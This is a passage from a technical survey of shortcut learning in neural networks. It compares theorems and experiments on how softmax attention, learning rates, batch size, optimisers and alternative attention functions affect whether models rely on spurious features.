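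The experiments matched the prediction. Accuracy on unequal stretches rose with the variety of lengths, and many of the errors came from copying the token at the position the shortcut indicates. Kawata and colleagues found a similar but less sharp transition when they trained all the parameters of a three-layer transformer at once, using AdamW, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes.

Both rules direct attention to the same token on every training sequence, so the theorem does not cover competition between an intended token and a shortcut token. The training data also contains no minority examples. The theorem does show that training can favor the other rule even when the shortcut is always right on the training data.

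### Why the opposite conclusions are compatible

The theorems differ in which feature offers gradient descent the stronger signal at the start:

| Work | Attention | Intended feature | Shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | No | XOR of two bits | One bit, almost always right | Shortcut first |
| Qiu and colleagues | No | Parity of many bits | Parity of fewer bits | Shortcut first if r is high enough |
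| Fazla and Hashemi | No | Any strength | Stronger, after multiplying by 2r − 1 | Shortcut first |
| Deng and colleagues | No | One patch | One patch | Either, depending on strength and r |
| Kawata and colleagues | Softmax | One rule for all lengths | One association per length | Either, depending on variety of lengths |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simplified transformer | Strongly correlated causes | Effects of the outcome | Causes only |

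"Strong correlation" also has two meanings here. LaBonte and Muthukumar mean that the shortcut agrees with the label in nearly every example, which favors the shortcut. For Zhang and colleagues, it means that the causal features are correlated with each other, and this favors those features instead.

In the XOR data, the two intended bits are independent and neither predicts the label on its own, so the condition for crowding-out looks very unlikely to hold. Reviews that contain several words of praise are closer to the causal data, because the words support the same verdict and often appear together. Reviews whose verdict depends on combining a negation with an adjective are closer to the XOR data.

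Attention does not explain the disagreement, because Deng and colleagues get both outcomes without it and Kawata and colleagues get both with it. The theorems also do not show what attention adds, since none of them compares a softmax layer with an otherwise identical network that lacks one.

### The unproved step for softmax attention

No published theorem appears to cover the full training of softmax attention from an ordinary initialization on data with an intended token, a shortcut token, and both majority and minority examples. Truong's convergence proof covers stochastic updates, but only for data with one signal. Varre and colleagues train scores and values together, but on a single target.

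The quantities D and S show where their argument breaks down. In the four-token model, the score rule implies that, measured by differences in exp(−score), the shortcut's lead over the intended token grows only while

D × b × v_short > S × c × v_int

where v_short and v_int are the two readouts. With a single target, D and S are the same number, so whichever token is ahead stays ahead. With minority examples, D can fall to zero or below while S stays positive, and the lead can reverse.

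Simple formulas describe both the start of training and the slowdown once the network relies only on the shortcut, so these two parts are tractable. The missing step is a proof that joint training takes the network from the start to the slowdown. Such a proof must show that D falls close to zero while the intended token's readout and attention weight are both still small. A complete theorem would also have to bound how long the slowdown lasts.

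A very strong shortcut does not guarantee this. In the four-token model, the shortcut's value score grows at a rate proportional to b², so raising b from 1.5 to 15 makes it grow about a hundred times faster, and attention has little time to move. By a rough calculation at r = 0.9, D then reaches zero with only about 0.28 of the attention on the shortcut, up from 0.25. The classifier relies on the shortcut almost entirely through its readout, and the intended token keeps nearly all its initial attention. The softmax adds much to the delay only if attention moves quickly enough compared with the values.

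## Learning rate, optimiser and the relative speed of values and attention

Three training settings influence how far attention moves towards a shortcut: the learning rate, how fast the attention scores change relative to the values, and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. A larger learning rate usually speeds up both scores and values, so results about large learning rates don't show what happens when only one of them speeds up.

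### Two learning rates in the four-token model

Suppose the attention scores have learning rate η_a and the readouts have learning rate η_v. While all margins are close to zero, the gap after k steps is

shortcut's score − intended token's score ≈ η_a η_v k² [(2r − 1)² b² − c²] / (8n²)

Doubling both learning rates quadruples the gap at a given step. Under gradient flow, the model still follows the same path, only twice as fast, whereas changing the ratio η_a / η_v changes the path.

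The table gives approximate results for the same strengths as before (c = 1, b = 1.5, r = 0.9). Time is the number of steps multiplied by η_v, and the two middle columns give the attention weights when the shortcut's lead is largest.

| η_a / η_v | Shortcut | Intended token | Intended token overtakes in attention | Minority examples become correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | t = 27 | t = 50 |
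| 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | t = 19 | t = 25 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.16 | t = 17 | t = 20 |

With slow attention, the weights have hardly moved by the time the minority examples start shifting them towards the intended token. The readout of the intended token, which is always correct, also passes the shortcut's at around t = 27, before attention clearly favours either token. This follows from the model rather than from an experiment. However, the shortcut can still act through its readout, and the classifier gets the minority examples wrong for twice as long as at equal speeds.

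At a ratio of 10, attention shifts much further toward the spurious token but still returns quickly. The plateau is long only at far higher ratios, where attention settles on the spurious token while the intended token's readout is still tiny. Multiplying the ratio by 100 makes attention settle about ten times sooner, when the intended token's readout is about a tenth as large. The plateau then lasts about ten times as long. By a rough calculation, it lasts several hundred units of time at a ratio of 10,000. Very fast attention can therefore take the model from an equal start to the shortcut-only state, which the earlier calculation had to assume.

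### Attention usually starts late

Most networks use one learning rate for all their weights, yet attention still tends to lag. Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the attention and output weights of their one-layer model together on strings from a 50-symbol alphabet. The output weights began to separate the target symbol from the others early. Attention began to do so only at about step 31 and had almost finished by step 127.

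They also compared training schedules on six tasks. The table gives test accuracy on the five classification tasks, averaged over 50 runs from random starting values. "Attention first" is one attention step followed by full training of the output weights, and "output first" adds one output step before the attention step.

| Task | Trained together | Output weights only | Attention first | Output first |
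|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain a given symbol? | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Does it contain either of two symbols? | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Does it contain both of two symbols? | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Do "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times? | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Predict the next symbol from pairs seen earlier | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The order matters least in the third row, where training attention alone reached 0.94. That model has four heads, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the random output weights of some heads already favour one of the target symbols, which would give attention a useful training signal from the start. They expect the order to matter most in narrow, shallow models.

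In the theorem, the attention step comes after the output step and is far larger. For 50 symbols, an error of 0.1 and a learning rate of 20 for the output step, the attention step needs a learning rate of almost 20,000.

None of these tasks contains a shortcut, and a single large attention step commits the model to whatever the output weights favour at that moment. When the same schedule is applied to the four-token model, the attention step moves towards the shortcut if the first output step has a learning rate below about 14. Above that, it moves towards the intended token, because the output step has reduced the majority residuals enough for the minority examples to determine the direction. Training the output weights before attention therefore helps only if they train for long enough.

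*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why attention learns more slowly than values, even without separate training schedules for the two. It studies a one-layer transformer trained by gradient flow from very small random weights. The model's attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and the gradient on both matrices is zero when all the weights are zero. The relative speed of attention therefore depends on the starting weights and the form of the model as well as on the learning rates.

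The training data are sequences in which each token repeats the previous one with probability λ and is otherwise drawn at random, with one token much more common than the rest. The current token is thus the only one that helps predict the next. Chen and colleagues divide training into four stages:

1. **Condensation.** The embeddings and the output matrix line up along a single direction set by the token frequencies, while attention hardly changes.
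2. **Focus.** The query and key matrices grow exponentially, and attention moves to the most common token.
3. **Dilution.** The embeddings of the common token and of the rarer tokens move in opposite directions, which weakens the focus.
4. **New direction.** Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens let the embeddings spread in a new direction, and another cycle begins.

In an experiment with four tokens, one token made up 75 per cent of the data. Attention to it rose between steps 350 and 550, after which the other tokens attended to it less. In a model trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the attention of the word "continue" changed in a similar way, settling first on the whitespace token and finally on "continue" itself.

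The common token in this theory isn't associated with any label, so it is a distraction rather than a shortcut. Still, the stages show that attention can concentrate on an unhelpful token early in training and later shift away from it. The proof covers one layer and one head, and treats each stage separately by approximating the equations near a point where training almost stops.

### Small steps and normalised steps

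Most proofs about attention assume gradient flow or a very small learning rate. For example, the convergence theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues requires a learning rate of at most 1/L, where L bounds how quickly the gradient can change. Their formula for L contains third and fourth powers of the size of the input, so doubling every embedding reduces the permitted learning rate by a factor of between 8 and 16.

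Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every step has the same length even when the gradient is tiny. If the steps are short, the parameters follow the same path as under gradient flow, but they do not slow down as the gradient shrinks.

In the two-token run of the value-softmax model, the leading token reached 0.91 of the attention at about t = 360 and 0.99 at about t = 480,000. The paths to those two points are only about 7 and 15 units long, so a model moving along them at a constant speed of 1 would arrive at about t = 7 and t = 15. It would therefore reach one-token attention early, whereas ordinary training approaches it too slowly to matter.

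Normalised steps would also shorten a shortcut plateau, where the gradient is small, provided they are small enough to avoid oscillation. When the shortcut is a permanent local optimum, as it can be with frozen values, normalised steps only make the model settle on the wrong token sooner.

### Large learning rates in trained networks

Experiments with larger steps are more encouraging than the small-step proofs might suggest. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks over a range of learning rates on data with planted or natural shortcuts. Most were image networks without attention, either fully connected or convolutional, including several sizes of ResNet. The only transformer was a Swin, an image model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

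In the planted data sets, the shortcut predicted the correct label in 90 or 97.5 per cent of training examples for most networks, but the correlation was absent from the test sets. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy in each range of learning rates. For the Swin, it gives accuracy on the worst-classified group.

| Data set | Intended feature and shortcut | Network | Learning rates | Accuracy, per cent |
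|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Longer and shorter parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3 to 85.7 |
| Colored MNIST | Digit shape and colour | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3 to 91.5 |
| Double MNIST | Left digit and brighter right digit | ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0 to 95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph and digit | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2 to 47.5 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph and digit | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2 to 35.4 |
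| CelebA | Correlated hair colour and gender | Swin transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9 to 48.2 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, though the fifth row shows almost no effect. The Swin's accuracy also rose, but much less than the ResNets' did on planted data. Barsbey and colleagues stopped each range of learning rates before training diverged or accuracy dropped sharply, so even the "large" rates were still usable.

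Most of the networks trained at a constant learning rate until they fitted every training example, so those with low learning rates had not stopped too early. The start of training seems to matter most. For a ResNet18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps, followed by 0.001, gave almost the same benefit as keeping it at 0.1 throughout.

Their explanation is that the network learns the shortcut first, and a large learning rate then makes its outputs grow quickly. The loss nearly vanishes on majority examples, where these large outputs are correct, but keeps growing on minority examples, where they are confidently wrong.

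In the name-only classifier of film reviews, for example, the majority and minority contribute equal and opposite gradients to the shortcut at margins of 2.2 and −2.2. If the outputs double, the residuals become 0.012 on the majority and 0.988 on the minority. The minority is only a tenth of the data, but its gradient against the shortcut is now about nine times as large as the majority's gradient in favour of it.

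Very small steps would not normally carry the classifier past the balance at 2.2, because the gradient on the shortcut shrinks to zero there. Large steps can overshoot it, as happens in the shortcut-only state of the four-token model at learning rates above about 10. That threshold is specific to the toy model, but overshooting is a kind of behaviour that gradient flow excludes.

Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy on the unbiased test set correlated strongly with the highest share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples at any point in training. In one fully connected network, large updates repeatedly reduced a neuron's reliance on the shortcut after that reliance had built up. These observations fit the explanation but don't rule out others, because a higher learning rate also changes much else about training. Their formal result concerns the ratio of the two groups' losses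 as the outputs grow, and doesn't prove that the model uses the intended feature by the end of training.

### Batch size and the noise in SGD

In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) prove for linear models that SGD reduces reliance on a spurious feature, which they attribute to the randomness of small batches. The effect grows with the learning rate and shrinks as batches get larger. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, does not reduce this reliance and may increase it.

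Their account builds on a result from Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. With a small but finite learning rate ε, the average path of SGD stays close to gradient flow on a modified loss:

modified loss = original loss + (ε/4) × average squared length of the batch gradients

The average squared length of the batch gradients is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variation between batches. Full-batch gradient descent also penalises the first term. The second is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so SGD has an extra penalty, proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, on differences between the gradients of individual examples.

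A shortcut-only classifier is such a solution. At r = 0.9, the pull on the shortcut's contribution to the margin is 0.1 upwards on each majority example and 0.9 downwards on each minority example. The average pull is zero, so full-batch gradient descent applies no penalty in that direction. But the average squared pull is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. For a classifier that uses the intended feature to get a margin of 4 on every example, it is about 0.0003, nearly 300 times smaller. The variation between small batches therefore penalises the shortcut solution more than the intended one.

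A summary of *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* on the website Paper Notes lists accuracies on the worst-classified group at different batch sizes. On Waterbirds, with the best of six learning rates at each size, accuracy was 79.7 per cent with batches of 8 and 68.2 per cent with batches of 256. For BERT, the tests kept the learning rate fixed:

| Data set | Small batches | Large batches |
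|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 76.8 (8 examples) | 75.2 (256 examples) |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 60.7 (8 examples) | 53.7 (128 examples) |

In the summary, the gain for a transformer is 7 percentage points on one data set and less than 2 on the other. *The Silent Helper*, a shorter study of the same effect, also finds that stronger implicit regularisation raises accuracy on the worst-classified group, and by more than the improvement in overall accuracy would explain.

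Confident mistakes and variation between batches are related explanations, since both depend on minority examples producing large gradients that oppose the shortcut. Large full-batch steps can also overshoot and produce confident mistakes, so the first explanation seems to predict some benefit from full-batch training, but Mirzaie and colleagues report none. The modified loss is an approximation for small learning rates, whereas Barsbey and colleagues used rates close to the point of instability. In their tests on Colored MNIST with a ResNet18, varying only the batch size moved accuracy between 68.4 and 90.3 per cent, almost as wide a range as varying the learning rate did.

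Small random batches don't guarantee that a network avoids the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD learns the shortcut first in a network without attention, although their theorem requires batches so large that the extra penalty would be very small.

Two of the models in these learning-rate and batch-size tests, Swin and BERT, are transformers. Their accuracy doesn't show whether they relied less on the shortcut because attention moved away from it or because its values shrank. The tests also changed how the whole network trained, so they can't confirm the four-token model's prediction about the ratio of the two speeds.

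### Sign gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam

Most transformers are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Parameters with small gradients therefore move almost as far as those with large ones. Sign gradient descent is a simpler version that moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

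This removes the shortcut's early advantage in the four-token model. Both readouts start with positive gradients, so they grow equally fast even though the shortcut's gradient is larger. Both tokens then have above-average value scores, so their attention scores also rise equally fast. Each token's share of the attention reaches about 0.45 before the minority examples reverse the shortcut's score, after which the intended token leads. The condition (2r − 1)b > c no longer determines which token leads early on.

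The same property is dangerous when the weak gradients come from noise. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs with two tokens. One carries the class signal in a single coordinate, and the other contains noise that is spread over many coordinates and unique to each example. The model has a softmax attention layer with trainable queries, keys and values, followed by a fixed linear layer.

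A small calculation shows why the update rule matters. Suppose the signal has size 1, each of 200 examples has noise of typical size 1 in 100 coordinates, and no two examples share a noise coordinate. Leaving out factors common to signal and noise, each step of ordinary gradient descent changes the model's response to the signal by 1, because all the examples contribute, and its response to one example's noise by 100/200 = 0.5. Sign gradient descent also changes the response to the signal by 1, but it moves all 100 noise coordinates by a full step, which changes the response to that example's noise by about 80.

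Li and colleagues prove that training then goes through four stages. The step numbers come from one of their simulations.

1. **Steps 0 to 2.** The values begin to fit the noise in each training example, while queries and keys stay near their starting points.
2. **Steps 2 to 10.** Each query neuron's response to an example's noise takes the same sign as the matching key neuron's response, and the two then grow together.
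3. **Steps 10 to 40.** The summed noise responses determine the signs of the query and key responses to the signal, in a kind of majority vote. The attention weights are still close to one half.
4. **Steps 40 to 2,000.** When the noise token supplies the query, the attention weight on the signal token falls rapidly to zero. The remaining noise responses then change sign to match those of the signal.

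Here too the values move first and attention follows, but by then the values have learned noise. By the end, attention on the training examples has moved almost entirely to the noise tokens. The training loss shrinks exponentially while the test loss stays high. A high test loss doesn't by itself mean wrong answers, and the error rate in this model depends on the size of the starting weights.

The theorem assumes very small steps and noise so strong that the noise vector is longer than the signal by a factor of order n², where n is the number of training examples. In Sakamoto and Sato's terms, n × SNR² is then at most of order 1/n³, far inside the region where attention memorises, so ordinary gradient descent would probably lead to some memorisation too. Experiments on noisy images of handwritten digits give better evidence that the optimiser matters. Ordinary gradient descent had a lower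 test loss there than sign gradient descent or Adam at every noise level tested. Adam followed similar stages on the artificial data, but with typical settings it didn't always show the final change of sign.

Adam can do better than SGD on shortcuts that many examples share. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues prove that, for a small network without attention, gradient flow learns a simple linear rule, while sign gradient descent also uses a second, weaker feature. They then trained a ResNet18 on images that paired a photograph with a digit. The photograph determined the label, and the digit agreed with the label in 95 per cent of training examples.

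| Accuracy on the worst-classified group, per cent | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Digit replaced by black | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0 | 84.7 |

The network trained with Adam learned more about the photographs, but its 14 per cent accuracy is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it also relied heavily on the digit. Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments, choosing the learning rate and other settings separately for each optimiser. Adam again gave higher accuracy on the worst-classified group.

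These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because equal-sized updates help any feature with a weak gradient. The network relies less on the shortcut if that feature is the intended one, but memorises more easily if it is noise unique to one example. Real data sets with a shortcut contain both the intended feature and such noise, so Adam's overall effect on a softmax layer depends on which it helps more. None of these theorems covers data with both a shared shortcut and noise unique to each example.

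## Experiments that change or replace the softmax

In the shortcut-only state of the four-token model, the intended token's readout grew about 35 times more slowly than at the start of training. A factor of 12.5 came from attention that the softmax had moved to the shortcut. A sigmoid would instead turn each score into a weight separately. If every weight started at 0.25, the intended token's weight would stay there while the shortcut's rose, because a token with a value score of zero would get no gradient on its attention score. The intended token's readout would grow only about 2.8 times more slowly than at the start. The classifier would still learn the shortcut first, but the plateau should be much shorter.

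Several groups have altered or replaced the softmax in trained transformers, though seldom with a shortcut in the data.

### A search task with an easy marker

Govindarajan and colleagues did plant a shortcut. Each input is a sequence of vectors. The first half of each vector holds ten real numbers, and the second half marks one of ten possible answers. The network has to find the one unusual vector and report its answer. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

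In the ordinary vectors, the ten numbers are independent standard normal values, which gives the first half a typical length of about 3.2. The unusual vector comes in two forms, each in about half of the samples:

- **Unmarked.** The numbers come from a different normal distribution, also centred on zero. The typical length is about 10, and the direction varies from sample to sample.
- **Marked.** The numbers lie close to a fixed bias vector b, which is the same in all these samples.

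A dot product with b is enough to find every marked vector. No fixed direction identifies the unmarked ones, because they are as likely to point against it as along it. The marker never indicates a wrong answer, so this task has no minority examples like the unfavourable reviews of Spielberg films. But half of the samples lack the marker, and a network that relies on it gets most of those wrong.

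The network had one layer and one head. Govindarajan and colleagues trained it 750 times with each form of attention, combining five versions of the data, five random starts, six learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.01 and five strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Some networks never rose above chance, and others scored above 90 per cent on both training and test samples. The rest got stuck relying on the marker, with a training accuracy of 50 to 80 per cent and a test accuracy of 20 to 40 per cent.

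A simple estimate gives similar figures. The unusual vector is in its most common position about 20 per cent of the time. A network that follows the marker when it is present, and otherwise takes its answer from that position, would be right on about 28 per cent of unmarked samples, including lucky guesses. It would be right on 64 per cent of the training set. The low test accuracy also implies that few or no test samples contained the marker.

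### How queries and keys amplify each other

An attention score is proportional to the length of the query, the length of the key and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A longer query sharpens the attention of its own token, while a longer key receives more attention from every query that points roughly in its direction.

When attending to b lowers the loss, training makes the key matrix stretch vectors along b, so the keys of marked vectors keep getting longer. Govindarajan and colleagues saw this growth in the failed runs. The keys of unmarked answer vectors were no longer than those of ordinary vectors.

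Longer keys make the queries grow faster and vice versa, so the growth accelerates. For example, if one query and one key are free vectors of length 1 that point the same way, and the loss pushes their score up with a constant strength of 1, then under gradient flow each length grows at a rate equal to the other length. After 2 units of time, both lengths are about 7.4 and the score has risen from 1 to about 55. A score trained directly would have reached only 3. The networks in the experiment used AdamW, whose steps depend less on the size of the gradient, so their growth probably accelerated less.

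Tokens with little attention hardly affect the updates, so the network stops learning anything new from the marked samples. The unmarked samples contain no long key, so on them a network that has learned to amplify one direction would probably attend to whichever ordinary vector lies furthest along that direction. With long queries, this attention could also be nearly saturated and therefore slow to change.

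### Fixing the length of the keys

Govindarajan and colleagues' remedy, QUEST, rescales every key to length 1 and leaves the queries unchanged. A token can then no longer gain attention by having a long key, but the length of each query still determines how sharp its attention is. They compared QUEST with rescaling only the queries (QNorm) and rescaling both (QKNorm). The success rates for QUEST and QKNorm come from the text of their paper, and the other two figures come from a summary of their work on the website Paper Notes.

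| Form of attention | Rescaled to length 1 | Runs that learned the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Neither | 25% |
| QNorm | Queries | 49% |
| QUEST | Keys | 58% |
| QKNorm | Both | about 0% |

Rescaling either queries or keys stops them from amplifying each other. QNorm does this while letting keys grow, and it achieves 24 of the 33 percentage points that QUEST gains over standard attention. The mutual amplification therefore seems to matter more than key length alone. These rates average over all settings, so they partly measure how many learning rates work at all. QUEST also worked across a wider range of settings, though 42 per cent of its runs still failed.

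Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the failure of QKNorm to the loss of information about vector length, the first clue to the unusual vector. That cannot be the whole explanation, because QUEST also discards the lengths of the keys. In this one-layer network, the only query that affects the answer is the same for every input. One version of QKNorm has a trainable scale for each head, which could have the same effect as the length of that query. That version of QKNorm and QUEST can therefore represent the same solutions, so the difference in their results must come from how they train.

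All four methods keep the softmax, so the experiment shows that the way a network computes its scores affects whether it gets stuck. It does not test the competition between tokens that the softmax creates.

On ImageNet, QUEST raised the accuracy of a small image transformer from 72.6 to 73.4 per cent, averaged over three runs. The images had no planted shortcuts, so this is a gain in general accuracy. QUEST's tolerance of larger learning rates may matter more. With a somewhat larger model, training with standard attention crashed at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, while QUEST reached 67.9 and 67.0 per cent. In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, large learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts, so a form of attention that tolerates them could help indirectly, although nobody appears to have tested this combination.

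*Self-Adjust Softmax* changes the softmax itself by multiplying each attention weight by its own score. This preserves a gradient for a token that already has nearly all the attention. In its simplest form, the slope of token i's new weight with respect to its score is

s_i + a_i s_i (1 − s_i)

This still approaches zero when s_i does, so an intended token that had lost its attention would gain little. A normalised version of the method only slightly lowered language models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error), for example from 6.70 to 6.63 on a collection of scientific papers.

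### Weights that do not compete

Varre and colleagues removed the competition between tokens by replacing the softmax in their value-softmax model with a sigmoid or ReLU applied to each token separately. Attention did not polarise with either replacement, under logistic or squared loss.

How strongly attention narrows depends on how steeply the weight rises with the score, as well as on dividing the weights by their sum. When each weight was the score itself divided by the sum of the scores, the narrowing was typically too weak to leave one token with all the attention. With squared scores, attention could again narrow to a single token.

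They found a similar pattern in two-layer transformers trained to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in a random sequence. They counted the heads that put more than 90 per cent of their attention on the first token at positions where no informed prediction was possible. These heads, a form of attention sink, were consistently more common when the attention weights were positive and normalised, even when the weights came from a sigmoid divided by its sum, so the exponential function is not essential. When the training loss ignored predictions at the random positions, almost no sinks formed with any type of attention.

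*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a second reason for this concentration. In its task, the model must respond differently only at a trigger token. The paper proves that a softmax model with low loss must attend strongly to the first token at all other positions. In experiments with one layer and one head, softmax put nearly all the attention there, while ReLU attention reached comparable accuracy with almost none. Softmax weights must sum to one even when no token is useful, whereas ReLU weights can all be zero. If the first token's value adds nothing to the output, this kind of sink is harmless and doesn't indicate a shortcut.

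Varre and colleagues tested whether the difference persists at scale by comparing two pretrained language models with 7 billion parameters each, one with softmax attention and one with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The models had matching settings and training compute. On 1,000 text samples, they measured the average share of a head's total attention that went to its top token. This share was much higher across the heads of the softmax model. The result supports the prediction about concentration, but it does not show whether the top tokens were intended tokens, shortcuts or sinks.

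A milder change, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights can sum to less than one. This weakens the competition between tokens but can still increase focus. In a task with one relevant token and several hidden signal directions, Sagitova and colleagues found that heads with softmax-1 focused more on the relevant token than ordinary softmax heads did, and made smaller errors. This is likely because a head whose direction does not fit the input can output almost nothing instead of adding noise.

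### Reversing a prediction with one token

In one test, Varre and colleagues trained a softmax model with one layer and one head on inputs of about ten tokens, where any single token was enough to identify which of four labels was correct. After training, they took two inputs with different labels and swapped the token with the highest attention score in each. The model's prediction often switched to the other input's label.

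About nine in ten tokens still pointed to the original label. If all values were equally strong, the new token would need more than half the attention to reverse the answer.

The exchange worked less often in models with more heads and layers. Each head in these models still concentrated its attention, but different heads attended to different tokens. If four heads attend to four different tokens, exchanging one token changes only a quarter of the classifier's input. Varre and colleagues also recorded the highest success rate for any head in any layer, and this rate fell in larger models even though they gave the exchange more chances to work.

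None of these tokens is spurious, so the fading does not show that larger models are less prone to shortcuts. Extra heads help here because every token they might attend to is informative. If the same shortcut is the easiest feature for every head to learn, they could all learn it.

### Five kinds of attention in image transformers

In *Your Attention Matters*, Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of alternatives. They trained image transformers with five kinds of attention on three collections of photographs, and added artificial fog to the training images, the test images or both. They tuned the settings for each kind of attention separately, using clean images.

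Three of the alternatives were sigmoid attention, linear attention and cosine attention. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a function that takes less compute, and cosine attention uses only the angle between query and key. The fourth, doubly stochastic attention, keeps the softmax but requires the weights each token receives from the others to sum to one, as well as the token's own attention weights, so no token can receive most of the attention in the image.

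The table gives the accuracy with fog in both training and test images. The figure in brackets is that accuracy as a percentage of the same model's clean accuracy.

| Data set | Softmax | Sigmoid | Linear | Cosine | Doubly stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5 (92.0) | 76.5 (87.6) | 1.0 (1.1) | 81.9 (92.5) | 84.0 (95.5) |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0 (80.0) | 40.0 (70.0) | 1.0 (1.8) | 48.4 (78.1) | 48.5 (81.9) |
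| Imagenette | 73.0 (94.8) | 63.0 (92.6) | 73.0 (96.1) | 69.0 (91.8) | 75.2 (99.9) |

Doubly stochastic attention kept the largest share of its clean accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of data set and fog setting, though some of the margins were tiny. On CIFAR-100, its absolute accuracy was lower than softmax's in every setting. Sigmoid attention did worse than softmax on both measures in all nine combinations. Removing the competition between tokens therefore did not make these models more robust, and limiting how much attention any token can receive seems more promising.

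Linear attention's 1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues blame unstable gradients, and a failed run or a recording error would explain the figure better than sensitivity to fog would. Fog appears in images of every class, so it does not predict the label and is not the kind of spurious correlation that the paper's title mentions. The results show how the models handle poor image quality, and a test with a planted shortcut could rank the five differently.

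### Where the competition helps

The same competition can help a network find the right tokens, as in an experiment from *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025). Each input is a string of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the negative of the product of two of them, whose positions the network has to discover. Two attention heads each compute a weighted average of the numbers, and a fixed output layer multiplies the two averages and reverses the sign. Training changes only the queries, which determine how much attention each position gets.

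Neither relevant number predicts the label alone, so each head depends on the other for a useful gradient. At first, the benefit of putting more attention on one relevant position is proportional to the other head's attention on the other relevant position, which is about 1/30. The softmax multiplies this benefit by the position's own attention weight, also about 1/30, so the scores barely move at an ordinary learning rate. As one head attends more to its relevant position, the gradient for the other head grows. The queries start in opposite directions, which helps the heads settle on different positions.

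Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that a single step is enough if the learning rate is very large, about 80,000 for the sizes in this experiment. They compared softmax with linear attention and with erf attention, which applies an S-shaped function to each score separately. They ran each one 50 times at this learning rate and 50 times at a learning rate of 2. A model that always outputs zero would have a loss of 1.

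| Attention | Learning rate about 80,000 | Learning rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Almost all runs converge within a few passes through the data | Heads gradually settle on different relevant positions |
| Linear | Loss fluctuates around 0.5, and about half of the runs converge much later | More than half of the runs fail |
| Erf | Loss stays around 0.9 in most runs | More than half of the runs fail |

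The larger learning rate comes from the theory for softmax, so that column may be unfair to the alternatives. The second column is a fairer test, but searching over more learning rates would have given stronger evidence.

Linear attention also does worse than softmax on the single-location regression task of Duranthon and colleagues. In one version of the task, as sequences get longer, the lowest error linear attention can achieve approaches that of a model that ignores its input, while softmax can predict perfectly at any length. The advantage depends on the task. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025), a study of models that learn from examples in their prompt, linear attention consistently did better than softmax. As prompts grew longer, the gap narrowed and the two followed more similar paths during training.

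The sparse XOR data contain no shortcut, because the other 28 numbers are random. Adding a single shortcut number, like the one LaBonte and Muthukumar used, would not mislead this network, because its output stays the same when every number changes sign, so it cannot copy one number. A second pair of numbers could act as a shortcut if the negative of their product had the same sign as the label in 90 per cent of examples. If these numbers had size 1.2 instead of 1, the initial push towards them would be 0.8 × 1.2² = 1.15 times the push towards the intended pair, ignoring a small correction. A very large first step would then move both heads' attention to the shortcut pair, through the same competition between positions that selects the right pair when there is no shortcut.

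## Small transformers with a planted shortcut: one layer against two

Chou and Hoang planted a shortcut in every training example and varied how often it was right (the agreement rate), the number of layers and the number of heads. With one layer, their softmax transformers relied on the shortcut when the agreement rate was high. With two layers, the networks instead learned the true rule more often as the agreement rate rose.

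### The task and the results

Each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is the parity of their sum (odd or even). The shortcut is the parity of the largest number or, in a second version, of the first number. It agrees with the label exactly when the other four numbers have an even sum, so r is the share of training sequences where they do.

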